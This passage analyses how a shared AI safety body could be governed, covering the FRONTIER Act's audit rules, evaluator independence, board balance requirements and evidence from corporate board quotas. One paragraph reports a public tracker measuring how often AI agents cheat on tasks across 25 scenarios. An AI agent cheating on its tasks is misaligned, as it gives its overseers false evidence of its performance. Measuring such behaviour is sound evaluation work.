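The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, would turn some of these safeguards into law. It provides for an ordinary compliance audit and a more demanding review by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

| | Compliance audit (section 4) | Verification organisation (section 5) |
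|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Left to regulations |
| Payment | May not depend on the result | No rule in this section |
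| Who receives the report | The developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to officials | The government and the developer at the same time |

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a valuable protection. A developer that sees a draft first can dispute each sentence with an evaluator that wants its contract renewed. If the government already has the report, the developer can still dispute the original finding but cannot suppress it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verification organisation what it planned to do, and the organisation would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough.

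Both kinds of auditor would be entitled to access the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably need. Developers could impose security measures, which for the compliance audit may include a ban on taking notes or removing documents from the building. A verification organisation would have to describe in its report any important limit on what it saw. A developer that wrongly refused access would risk the bill's daily fines.

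The rules on funding are weaker. Each very large developer would choose its own verification organisation, and the July text sets no cap on how much an organisation may depend on a developer's fees. Section 3 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on the organisations' conflicts of interest and on reporting their sources of funding. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the department would have to revoke a licence if that changed. Officials would decide what "independent" means, so an organisation with a single client might or might not qualify. Section 7 would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the organisations were independent in practice.

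The bill also tries to deter leniency by putting the evaluator's licence at risk. A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost the evaluator $3 million on average, but under this rule the same report might allow it to keep its licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach to verification, argues that competing organisations would keep improving their methods because the government could remove those whose work failed.

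That argument depends on failures coming to light. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a lenient verification organisation could go years without one. Meanwhile, some developers would choose the most lenient organisation available. The bill also protects verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A small non-profit might refuse the work without that protection, but the protection leaves revocation as nearly the only way to discipline these organisations.

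The bill, which was still in committee in September, is unlikely to become law in this form. On November 19, Trahan released only a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The text was still not out ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the update would let stronger state laws survive. The July version would have barred new state duties on third-party audits, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* listed laws in California, New York and Illinois among its targets. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

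### When a developer pays in access

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still lose access to their unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may hold back criticism to avoid this. Lost access is harder to replace than lost funding, because only Anthropic, for example, can provide its internal data.

The auditor's access also limits how much an audit can prove. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires the auditor to see more private information and examine the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. If a company refuses access without a good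 reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

METR has relied on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up.

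The reason is plausible, since a description of how to improve models faster would be valuable to any rival. Because of the redactions, though, readers must still take the central estimate largely on trust, and the company being assessed decided what they could see. METR depended on the company for access but still said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

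A third party could decide disputes over redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal or state officials who thought a redaction in a verification report went too far could ask the Commerce Department to review it within 30 days, with access to the full text. A shared body could offer the same kind of review without a law, as long as the reviewer did not work for a rival developer that would benefit from reading the redacted text.

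Gray Swan, a security start-up, sells private tests to developers but pays for its public tests itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Anyone can buy access to released models, so no developer had to agree to the comparison or approve the results.

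Public tests of this kind can't cover a model before its release or reveal how a company uses it internally. Gray Swan pays for the tests itself, but it still isn't fully independent, because the companies it ranks are possible customers for its private work. A low score might lead a developer to hire Gray Swan to fix the problem, or to take its business elsewhere. Gray Swan could let readers judge this by listing which ranked companies are clients and what share of its income each provides.

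OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an outsider at most labs can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but can't stop anything. A company that promises permanent access could also withdraw it after a bad report. Nguyen and colleagues propose a multi-year agreement covering both funding and access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either one. The agreement could also name someone outside the company who must approve any decision to end an evaluator's access.

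## Diversity and balance requirements

A board can meet every independence requirement and still leave out most of the people its decisions affect, or have members so alike that they all make the same mistake. Many bodies try to prevent both problems with rules about the mix of members, such as a limit on seats per industry or country. But a rule that gives affected groups a voice can fail to reduce shared mistakes, and vice versa.

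### Voice and accuracy

Suppose a shared body must decide whether a developer may release a model that might help criminals attack hospital computers. The likelihood of an attack is a question of fact. To answer it well, the body needs people who know the subject and tend to make different mistakes, so they can correct one another. How much risk to accept is a question of values, which expertise in AI doesn't settle, and hospitals have a good claim to a say in it.

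Reserving seats for a hospital association, a trade union and a consumer group would give those groups representation. But if all three relied on the same developer's test report, they would share any error in it. A rule that no two members may have worked for the same lab might improve the board's factual judgement, but it could also produce a board of twelve computer scientists with nobody representing hospitals.

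*Fairly Balanced* (Brown, 2008) found that American officials assess experts on government advisory committees by professional competence and representatives by political interests. They also check experts for conflicts of interest, but not representatives, who are supposed to take a side. In 2004 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, criticised agencies that had avoided this check by appointing people as "representatives" of a field of expertise. An AI body could make the same mistake by appointing a professor who has a grant from an AI developer as a representative of "academia".

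### The one-third limit on safety standards

The American National Standards Institute accredits the organisations that write voluntary US standards. Under the usual criteria in ANSI (2025), no interest category may hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that votes on a safety standard, or a majority of the seats on a committee that votes on any other standard. A committee must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. The general interest category is only for people who fit no other category. Committees usually classify members by the interests of their employer or sponsor.

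On a committee of twelve, AI developers could therefore hold at most four seats. They could not pass a standard alone, but under a voting rule that ANSI gives as an example, they could block one if a single other member abstained. The rule requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, to be in favour. If the four developers opposed a strict test and the other eight members supported it, the test would just pass. If one of the eight abstained, support would fall to seven of eleven, or 64%, and the test would fail.

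The limit also depends on how the committee draws its categories. If it put developers of open and closed models in separate categories with four seats each, developers would hold eight of the twelve seats and could pass a standard without any other votes. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance requirement, but open and closed developers have different interests, so someone would have to judge whether the split was made for that purpose. ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing.

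A committee that lacks balance must look for members from the underrepresented interest groups, unless ANSI has approved another way to measure balance. Looking may not be enough if, for example, a small charity can't spare anyone for months of meetings. The rule is also meant only to prevent dominance by one interest group, so a committee of four developers, four business customers and four academics would satisfy it even if all twelve had trained in the same few laboratories.

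### The EU and UN panels

Two official AI panels have balance requirements based on members' nationality rather than industry. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs a panel of experts who help enforce the EU's AI Act. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) governs a panel that writes an annual scientific report but makes no rules.

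| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 60 | 40 |
| Nationality | One to three from each country in the European Economic Area (EEA); at least four-fifths from those countries overall | At most two of any nationality |
| Employer | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | At most two with the same affiliation; no UN staff |
| Gender | Balance "to the extent possible" | Balance is a criterion, without a number |
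| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years |

Half of the EU panel's 60 seats go to one expert from each EEA country, meaning the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Commission can leave a country out if it has no qualified applicant or if including one would leave a gap in expertise. At most twelve members can come from the rest of the world, including the United States, where most frontier developers are based. These rules give every EEA country a voice, but they may well exclude some of the people who know frontier models best.

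The EU's independence rule has no cooling-off period, so an expert could join the panel days after leaving an AI lab. Experts must publicly declare any shares in AI companies, but owning shares doesn't automatically disqualify them. The Commission prefers the underrepresented sex only when two candidates are equally qualified, a much weaker rule than the fixed quotas some countries impose on company boards.

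A June draft from the United Nations (2025) capped the number of members of the same nationality, and a July draft from the United Nations (2025) capped the number with the same affiliation instead. The final resolution caps both. The nationality cap spreads the 40 seats over at least 20 countries, and the affiliation cap stops one company or university from filling many of them. But the resolution doesn't define affiliation or mention shared funders, so three professors at three universities could all depend on the same company's grants.

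The panel that took office in February 2026 has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The organisers had more than 2,600 applicants, about 65 for each seat, so they could meet several targets. A committee on tests for deceptive behaviour, for example, might have only a few dozen qualified candidates in the world, and each added requirement would exclude some of them.

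The EU also uses separate bodies for the two aims. In June 2026 it appointed the 60 experts on its scientific panel and a separate Advisory Forum with members from industry, civil society and academia (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Companies can argue for their interests in the forum, but people who work for AI providers can't sit on the panel. SAFA could copy this fairly easily, although members of a forum that only advises would have less influence than they would with a vote.

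### "Fairly balanced" membership

In the US, govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the membership of committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee performs, but it sets no numerical requirements. A separate clause guards against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. Agencies apply the balance requirement through a written plan, and GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011) offers advice on these plans. The law would cover a committee that advised CAISI, but not a private body such as SAFA.

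Judges have disagreed about what "fairly balanced" means. In the late 1980s, consumer groups sued because a federal committee on bacteria in food had no consumer representative. They lost on appeal in 1989 in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, and each of the three judges gave a different opinion. One thought the committee's work was mainly technical and its membership balanced enough. Another thought courts should not decide the question. Edwards dissented, arguing that food safety involves policy choices that directly affect consumers, so the committee needed someone with a background in consumer issues. He would have judged balance by members' jobs and backgrounds, because Congress had not meant courts to examine each member's opinions.

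A recent case concerned members' competence instead. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced. Only 6 of its 15 members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The judge blocked 13 appointees and suspended the committee's votes.

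The words "fairly balanced" have supported claims that a committee lacked a particular interest as well as claims that it lacked knowledge. That flexibility is useful, because a committee can meet any quota for nationality or gender and still know little about its subject. But officials can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a court, and a dispute can stop a committee's work. The vaccine committee had still not met by October 6, when an appeals court heard the government's case. At that hearing, the chief judge questioned the legal basis for blocking the appointees (Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026)).

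### How many separate opinions a panel is worth

Suppose twelve experts each estimate how many days of testing a model needs, and each typically misses by ten days. If their errors are unrelated, some guess too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and the average typically misses by 10/√12, or about 2.9 days. If the experts tend to miss in the same direction, less of the error cancels and the average is less accurate.

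The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no clue about another's, and 1 if their errors always move together. If each error has variance *σ*² (the square of its typical size), the average of *n* errors has variance

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

where *r* is the average correlation between pairs of members. The average of *m* unrelated errors has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of separate opinions that the panel is worth:

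*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between members' errors is *r* = 0.3, twelve members are equivalent to 12/4.3, or about 2.8, independent opinions, and their average typically misses by six days instead of the 2.9 days expected if their errors were uncorrelated. With *r* = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 5.7 independent opinions.

| Members | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
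|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Adding members to a panel barely improves its accuracy when they think alike. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that if every pair of experts has correlation *r*, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already called such limits "remarkably low". Four members with *r* = 0.1 are worth 3.1 independent opinions, slightly more than 24 members with *r* = 0.3. For accuracy, a small board with diverse views is therefore better than a large board of like-minded people.

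The formula assumes that members are equally accurate and that the body averages their estimates. It also leaves out any bias they share. If every expert underestimates the testing time by a week, the average will be a week too low however large the panel is. The formula also doesn't apply to how much risk to accept, because there is no correct answer for the average to approach.

### Why AI experts may be wrong together

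Nobody seems to have measured *r* for experts on AI safety, but researchers have measured it for AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

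Choosing models from different companies adds only limited diversity, because their errors are often correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data is one likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same company, but also between larger and more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

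People differ more than models do, so these figures are a poor guide to the value of *r* on a human panel. They are more useful as a warning against judging diversity by labels. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and a safety body that counts nationalities or job titles could overstate its own diversity in the same way.

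In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled why human judges agree. The central factor was how closely related the judges' pieces of evidence were. In AI safety, a few evaluators and developers produce most of the evidence. If a popular biology test misses a dangerous skill, a Brazilian professor and a Korean regulator who both rely on it will miss the skill too.

AI experts also share training, employers and funders. Many learned the subject in a few university departments or labs, and a handful of donors influence which risks they study. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, SAFA's possible scientific advisers, both worked at OpenAI, and METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. This shared history doesn't mean that they make the same mistakes, but a diversity rule based only on gender or current employer would overlook most of it and treat them as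 a diverse pair.

Drawing on more varied evidence can help more than adding members of different nationalities. Suppose twelve members from twelve countries all rely on one set of tests, giving each pair a correlation of 0.5. Together they provide the equivalent of 1.8 independent opinions. If they instead split into three groups of four, each relying on a different set of tests, and members of different groups have a correlation of only 0.1, the average over all 66 pairs falls to about 0.21 and the equivalent rises to 3.6 opinions. These correlations are invented, but a body could apply the idea by paying for a second, separately designed evaluation for important decisions.

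Different professions may also bring different evidence. Forum AI, which sells expert evaluations of AI models, says in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that it mixes former policymakers, journalists and academics, and that a "balanced nose count" of viewpoints is not the goal. The company has a commercial interest in praising its own experts, but an investigative journalist would probably notice different problems in an incident report than a machine-learning professor would.

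*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) cites an experiment in which people who saw one another's predictions gave more similar answers, which can make the group less accurate. Independent governors run this risk if they meet in advance, as they might to resist a bloc of industry votes. They could reduce it by each writing down an estimate before the discussion. They should also be careful about asking AI models to summarise the test results, since even models from rival companies could leave out the same warning sign.

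### Who should have a seat

Three proposals for an AI standards body would reserve seats for open-source developers, allied governments and public-interest organisations, mainly to give these groups a say.

The open-source seats that Hassabis proposed could prevent some badly designed rules. Closed developers might write a standard that requires a company to monitor its users, which an open-model developer can't do once people have downloaded the model. Someone who builds open models could suggest a different safeguard, such as testing how easily users can remove a model's refusals. But a governor who works for an open-model developer should count as an industry governor, not an independent one, because they have a financial interest in lenient tests, just as a governor from a closed lab does. The body would also have to decide whether a company that gives away small models but sells its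 best one can fill an open-source seat.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for the other two groups. They expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept the verdicts of an American, industry-funded body, which would make its approval less valuable to American companies selling abroad. They also think the public won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would add protected funding for assessments of rights such as privacy. Without money for tests, a public-interest governor could do little more than object.

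Rights groups objected to having government officials on GIFCT's advisory committee. The United States objected to the UN panel, saying it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent (Inquirer Plus). The General Assembly appointed the members anyway, by 117 votes to two (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The United States might object less to a few allies on an American body, especially if they had no vote on tests involving classified information.

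The broadest complaint is that the public has no say. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making the important decisions in private, and that SAFA would be no more democratic than the federal government's improvised approach. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

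The poll is good evidence that people want standards from someone other than the developers. It's weaker evidence for giving any particular person a seat, because an advocacy group's director isn't elected and may disagree with most of the public. Choosing ordinary people by lot would avoid that problem but create others. The better argument for public seats is that some questions are about values, and developers have no special right to answer them. But a seat doesn't guarantee influence, as Access Now found at the Partnership on AI.

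The usual objection to diversity requirements is that large, mixed boards decide slowly. In 1999, a committee with members from industry, labour, professional societies and other groups began writing an American standard for managing workplace safety. The draft was ready for public review about five years later, in September 2004, according to ISHN's *Critique ANSI's proposed safety and health standard* (2004).

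The committee's mix of members was probably one reason the standard took so long. ISHN's *ANSI safety health program standard effort keeps rolling* describes a split between large and small companies, including over whether employers should have to pay for training, and predicts a harder fight over outside audits. But one committee isn't enough evidence to tell how long a narrower one would have taken. ANSI also requires public comment and a written answer to each objector, which takes time on a committee of any size. The small firms objected to costs they would have had to bear, so a faster committee without them might have written a standard they couldn't afford to follow.

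A large panel can also give most of its work to small teams. For each task, the European Commission may appoint one panel member to lead and two to contribute. Three people can work quickly, but with *r* = 0.3 they are equivalent to only 1.9 independent opinions. The EU therefore requires a majority of the whole panel, or 31 of its 60 members, for the most serious step, a formal alert that a general-purpose model may be dangerous.

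## Whether fixed numbers work or get gamed

Many of the rules proposed for a shared AI safety body come down to a number, such as a majority of independent seats, a third of a committee for any one interest, or 15% of an evaluator's fees. A body can meet its number and still miss the aim behind it. Suppose a law required a shared body to give independent governors most of the seats on its board. Companies that disliked the law could respond in four ways without breaking it:

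- stop at the minimum, with five independent governors to four from industry;
- relabel, by counting as independent a professor whose laboratory lives on a developer's grants;
- leave the rule's reach, by moving their joint work to an organisation that the law does not cover;
- move the real decisions, for example to a technical committee that the companies control.

Most of the evidence on these responses comes from company boards, because governments have imposed fixed numbers on them and researchers could then follow hundreds of companies for years.

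### Stopping at the minimum

In 2013 the average board in the S&P 1500, an index covering about 90% of the American stock market by value, had 1.36 women. No law set a target, but newspapers criticized boards with few women and generally compared them with the average. *Diversity Thresholds* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether companies were treating that average as a goal. A company that wanted to be just above average would stop at two women.

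A computer simulation randomly reassigned the directors of 1,441 boards (13,440 seats) 10,000 times. Each board kept its size and each director kept the same number of seats. This gave the number of boards expected to have exactly two women if nobody paid attention to gender. The actual number was 12% higher, and in the S&P 500, whose larger companies attract more attention, it was 45% higher.

The excess also shifted with the average number of women per board. In 2002 and 2003, when the average was below one, more boards than expected had exactly one woman. From 2005 on, more than expected had exactly two. As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise with an irrelevant trait, the last digit of a director's age, and found no clustering.

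In the same data, though, boards with no women were 8% rarer than expected by chance in the S&P 1500 and 45% rarer in the S&P 500. So the informal target seems to have led some companies to appoint women to boards that would otherwise have had none, while making it easy for the rest to stop once they reached it.

In 2003 Norway's parliament required public limited companies by law to have about 40% of each gender among their directors. The law sets the minimum as a whole number, which is two of each gender on a board of four or five and three on a board of six to eight, so a board of six needs 50% women but a board of five needs only 40%. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Does Mandatory Board Gender-Balancing Reduce Firm Value?*, found that the share of boards with five members rose from 26% in 2001 to 43% in 2008, while the share with four or six fell from 37% to 19%. An all-male board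 of six that shrank to five had to find two women instead of three, and one that grew from four to five could appoint two women and lose only one man instead of two.

Companies can also make room for a newcomer by adding a seat, which dilutes the newcomer's vote. American boards do this about a third of the time when they appoint a woman, according to *Continuity and Change on Corporate Boards* (Cziraki, 2026). Most of these boards lose the extra seat within a year, and they are back to their old size within three years.

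If the founders of an AI body do only the minimum that a rule requires, that minimum almost entirely determines the makeup of the board. In the voting model used earlier, a board with five independent and four industry governors passed strict safety rules much less often than one with seven independent and four industry governors. Both boards have an independent majority. A founder who wants the second board has to require a lead of three in the by-laws, because requiring only a majority will probably produce the first.

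### Relabelling

The evidence that boards relabel people to satisfy a number is weaker, and comes mostly from cases where the label was already applied loosely. Examples include the Frontier Model Forum's four "independent" directors and the American boards that looked much less independent once researchers counted social ties. Neither case shows a company changing a label because of a new rule.

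A related weakness is that a quota may not count every seat. A 2011 French law requires 40% of each gender on the boards of large companies, but the count long left out some of the directors who represent employees. Glass Lewis' *Update on the State of Gender Diversity Within French Boards* describes how new rules in 2025 included representatives of employee shareholders in the 40% and set separate requirements for other employee representatives. Two of the 120 large companies in one French index then fell short because all three of their employee representatives were men. An AI body could leave a similar gap if it counted governors but not the non-voting observers, advisers and seconded staff who attend the same meetings.

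A company can also fill a required seat with someone who meets the definition and does nothing. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (Bertrand, Black and colleagues, 2019) found that women who joined boards after Norway introduced its quota were better qualified than the women who had served before it, and that the gap in qualifications between male and female directors narrowed. Norwegian businesses had warned that there were too few qualified women, and some people had expected companies to appoint weak candidates who would take little part.

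Eckbo and Ødegaard (2025), in *Director informativeness following board gender balancing*, tested the same worry with share prices. Norwegian directors have to report quickly when they buy shares in their own company, and the price tends to rise if investors think the buyer knows something. Before the quota, investors did not react to women's purchases. Afterwards they reacted about as strongly to women's purchases as to men's, which suggests that investors thought the new directors understood the business.

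Norway's rule was unusually hard to cheat, though, because a company can't easily misreport a director's gender. A rule requiring independent experts is much easier to get around, because a company can choose experts who meet every written test of independence but share its views.

### Leaving the rule's reach

Norway's quota covered public limited companies but not private ones, and the penalty for breaking it was liquidation. No company has been liquidated for breaking it, perhaps because companies that disliked the quota could become private ones. *Does mandatory gender balance work?* (Bøhren and Staubo, 2013) found that 51% of the companies covered when the law passed in 2003 had changed their legal form by the time the quota became binding, excluding those that merged or went bankrupt.

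Companies listed on the Oslo stock exchange mostly remained public limited companies. Only that form can be listed there, so changing form would have meant giving up the listing, while an unlisted company gave up very little by changing. Being listed cut the odds of changing form by 69%.

Researchers disagree about how many of these companies left because of the quota. Bøhren and Staubo found that companies with fewer women on their boards were more likely to leave. They also point out that departures far outnumbered arrivals after the law, but not before it or in neighbouring countries. Eckbo and colleagues think most departing companies had abandoned plans to list their shares and no longer needed the more expensive legal form.

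Part of the disagreement is statistical. Nearly every board was adding women year by year. A study that pools the years may compare companies that left early, when boards had few women, with companies that stayed longer, when boards had more. The companies that left will then look short of women even if the quota didn't affect their decision. Eckbo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies within the same year. Of the 264 unlisted companies, 150 changed form, and those furthest from the quota were no more likely to do so than the others.

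The two sides also disagree about which departures from the exchange to count. An earlier study had found that 46% of listed companies with no women on the board in 2002 had left the exchange by 2009, compared with 31% of the rest. But Eckbo and colleagues traced every departure in their own sample to a takeover or a bankruptcy, and a company would not go through either just to avoid appointing two directors.

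In a third test, Bertrand and colleagues looked at 380 companies that the law covered in 2003 and that still existed in 2008. Only 186 had kept their legal form, and companies with fewer women on their boards in 2003 were more likely to have changed it. Because the test compares boards in the same year, the general rise in women directors can't explain this result, but some companies may have changed form for other reasons. Cathrine Seierstad, a Norwegian management professor, said in Kilden's *Gender quotas on corporate boards?* (2023) that few companies had named the quota as their main reason. Companies may not admit such a motive, but the evidence suggests that the quota led some of them to change form, though probably far fewer than half.

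Norway has since closed most of the gap. By 2028 the quota will also cover private companies with at least 30 employees or sales above 50 million kroner, about $5 million.

California's quota was even easier to avoid. A 2018 law required listed companies with their principal executive offices in the state to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019, and up to three by the end of 2021. Eckbo and colleagues note that the law did not define a principal office and that companies reported its location themselves. Yet Gopal (2022) found that the law cut the share of all-male boards by 30 percentage points within a year. Companies evidently found it easier to add a director than to move their principal office or report that it had moved. A state court struck the law down in 2022.

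SAFA's members would have little to lose by leaving, like Norway's unlisted companies. The listed companies stayed because only companies under the quota could be listed, and SAFA does not yet offer its members a comparable benefit.

### Moving the decisions

A majority on the board means less if the board no longer decides much. Directors do much of their detailed work in the audit, pay and nominating committees. *Gender Quota and Inequalities inside the Boardroom* (Rebérioux and Roudaut, 2016) found that in France, newly appointed women without previous board experience were less likely than men to sit on or chair these committees, after allowing for differences in background. *At the Table but Can't Break Through Glass Ceiling* (2020) reports a similar pattern in the United States, which had no national quota. Women and members of minorities gained board seats but were less likely to hold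 leadership posts, despite stronger qualifications than other directors.

These findings may mean that companies kept power away from directors they had not wanted, but there are more innocent explanations. Newcomers often wait for important posts, and a chair may prefer someone she has worked with for years. In Norway, women's committee work increased after the quota. Neither study traced a decision from a full board to a smaller group that the rule did not cover.

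American rules on independent directors moved work into committees made up entirely of outsiders. These committees held a quarter of all directors' meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010, according to Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) in *Death by committee?*. This lets independent directors make more of the decisions, but they also found signs that it can impair communication, since the executives who know most about the company are absent.

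There is even less evidence on what happens before meetings. Directors who settle a question over dinner leave no minutes, so researchers have little to count, but that doesn't mean it seldom happens. In an AI body, the obvious place to look for decisions made before the board meets is the drafting committee, which a numerical rule for the board doesn't cover.

### Did Norway's quota achieve its aim?

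The quota met its target, with women's share of the seats rising from about 5% in 2002 to about 40% by the end of 2007. The main studies reach different conclusions about whether it did any good or harm, partly because they measure different things.

Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, asked whether the quota cost shareholders money. Share prices fell around February 2002, when a minister announced that the government planned to impose a quota. The average fall was 3.5% at companies with no women directors. Over the following years, the companies that had to change their boards most also lost value relative to their assets. Ahern and Dittmar concluded that owners had been choosing the boards that suited them best and that the law had forced them to choose worse ones.

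Eckbo and colleagues reworked the announcement study and found two problems. The first is that share prices tend to rise and fall together, so the price changes of 94 companies on a single day don't provide 94 separate pieces of evidence. The formula used earlier for like-minded experts applies here. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of share prices, which is typical for Oslo, the 94 companies were worth about nine independent ones, and the true margin of error is about 3.2 times what the original study assumed.

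The other problem is timing. The announcement came on a Friday, and the original study measured prices from two trading days before it to two trading days after. Prices fell most on the Monday, but other news on the Saturday had made a quota less likely. So if the Monday fall was related to the quota at all, prices fell because a quota had become less likely.

With these corrections, Eckbo and colleagues put the change at about −0.9% over two days, which they could not distinguish from zero. They call the effect negligible, which is a little too confident. The margin of error runs from roughly −4% to +2%, so the data fit a modest loss as well as no loss, but the announcement can't establish a large loss.

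Other findings about the quota are also disputed. Two other researchers, using data up to 2009, found that it reduced operating profits. Eckbo and colleagues extended the data to 2013 and found the reduction only in 2008, when the financial crisis may have hit public companies differently from private ones. Ahern and Dittmar also reported that the new female directors were much less likely than the men to have run a company, but much of that gap came from men who had run tiny firms. The share of directors who had been chief executive of a large company did not fall.

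Bertrand and colleagues asked whether the quota helped women in business generally. It helped those who got board seats, and the pay gap between men and women on the same boards shrank. But the study, which covered up to seven years after the quota became compulsory, found no solid evidence that other women in the same companies had moved up, that equally qualified women elsewhere earned more, or that more young women were choosing to study business.

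The quota may also have made boards more independent, which was not its aim. *Mandatory Gender Balance and Board Independence* (Bøhren and Staubo, 2016) reports that the average share of independent directors rose from 46% to 67%, because women directors were more often independent of the company than men. Bøhren and Staubo associate this rise with a loss of value, especially at small and young companies, and suspect that such companies need advice from insiders more than supervision. Their finding differs from the null results for listed companies, but it covers a broader group of companies, so both could be right.

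The law was very effective at controlling who sat on the board, but it mostly did not bring the benefits its supporters had hoped for in other women's careers. Similarly, a rule that most of a safety body's governors must be independent could produce an independent board within months without improving how the models are tested.

### When required outsiders help

Unlike Norway's gender law, American rules have required independence itself. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new laws and stock-exchange rules forced many companies to appoint more outside directors. The share of large companies with an independent majority on their boards rose from about 76% in 2000 to 94% by 2005.

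Duchin and colleagues studied these rules when they found that outsiders help only where they can easily learn about the business. According to a 2007 draft of the study, they measured how hard a company was to learn about by how many financial analysts followed it, how inaccurate the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much the analysts disagreed. Where many analysts made similar and accurate forecasts, an outsider could find out what she needed to know.

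Requiring the same number of outsiders at every company helped some companies and harmed others. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the requirement made no difference on average.

At a frontier AI company, outsiders would learn much more if evaluators with permanent access to its systems reported directly to the governors. The same five independent seats could therefore help a lot or very little, depending on access that the seat rule doesn't cover.

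### The dispute over mutual fund boards

Mutual funds are a closer match for a shared safety body than ordinary companies are. A fund is legally separate from the management company that created and runs it, and it has its own board. The board must approve the management company's fee, so directors bargain on investors' behalf with the company that usually picked the first directors.

American law has required at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent since 1940, and in 2001 the SEC in effect raised this to a majority. In 2003, investigators found that several fund companies had let favoured clients trade at ordinary savers' expense. In 2004 the SEC voted three to two to require that the chair and 75% of directors be independent.

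The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not properly considered the costs. The SEC adopted the rule again about a week later, but in 2006 the court threw it out because the agency had relied on cost figures that the public had no chance to comment on. The SEC never brought the rule back, but most fund boards have since reached 75%.

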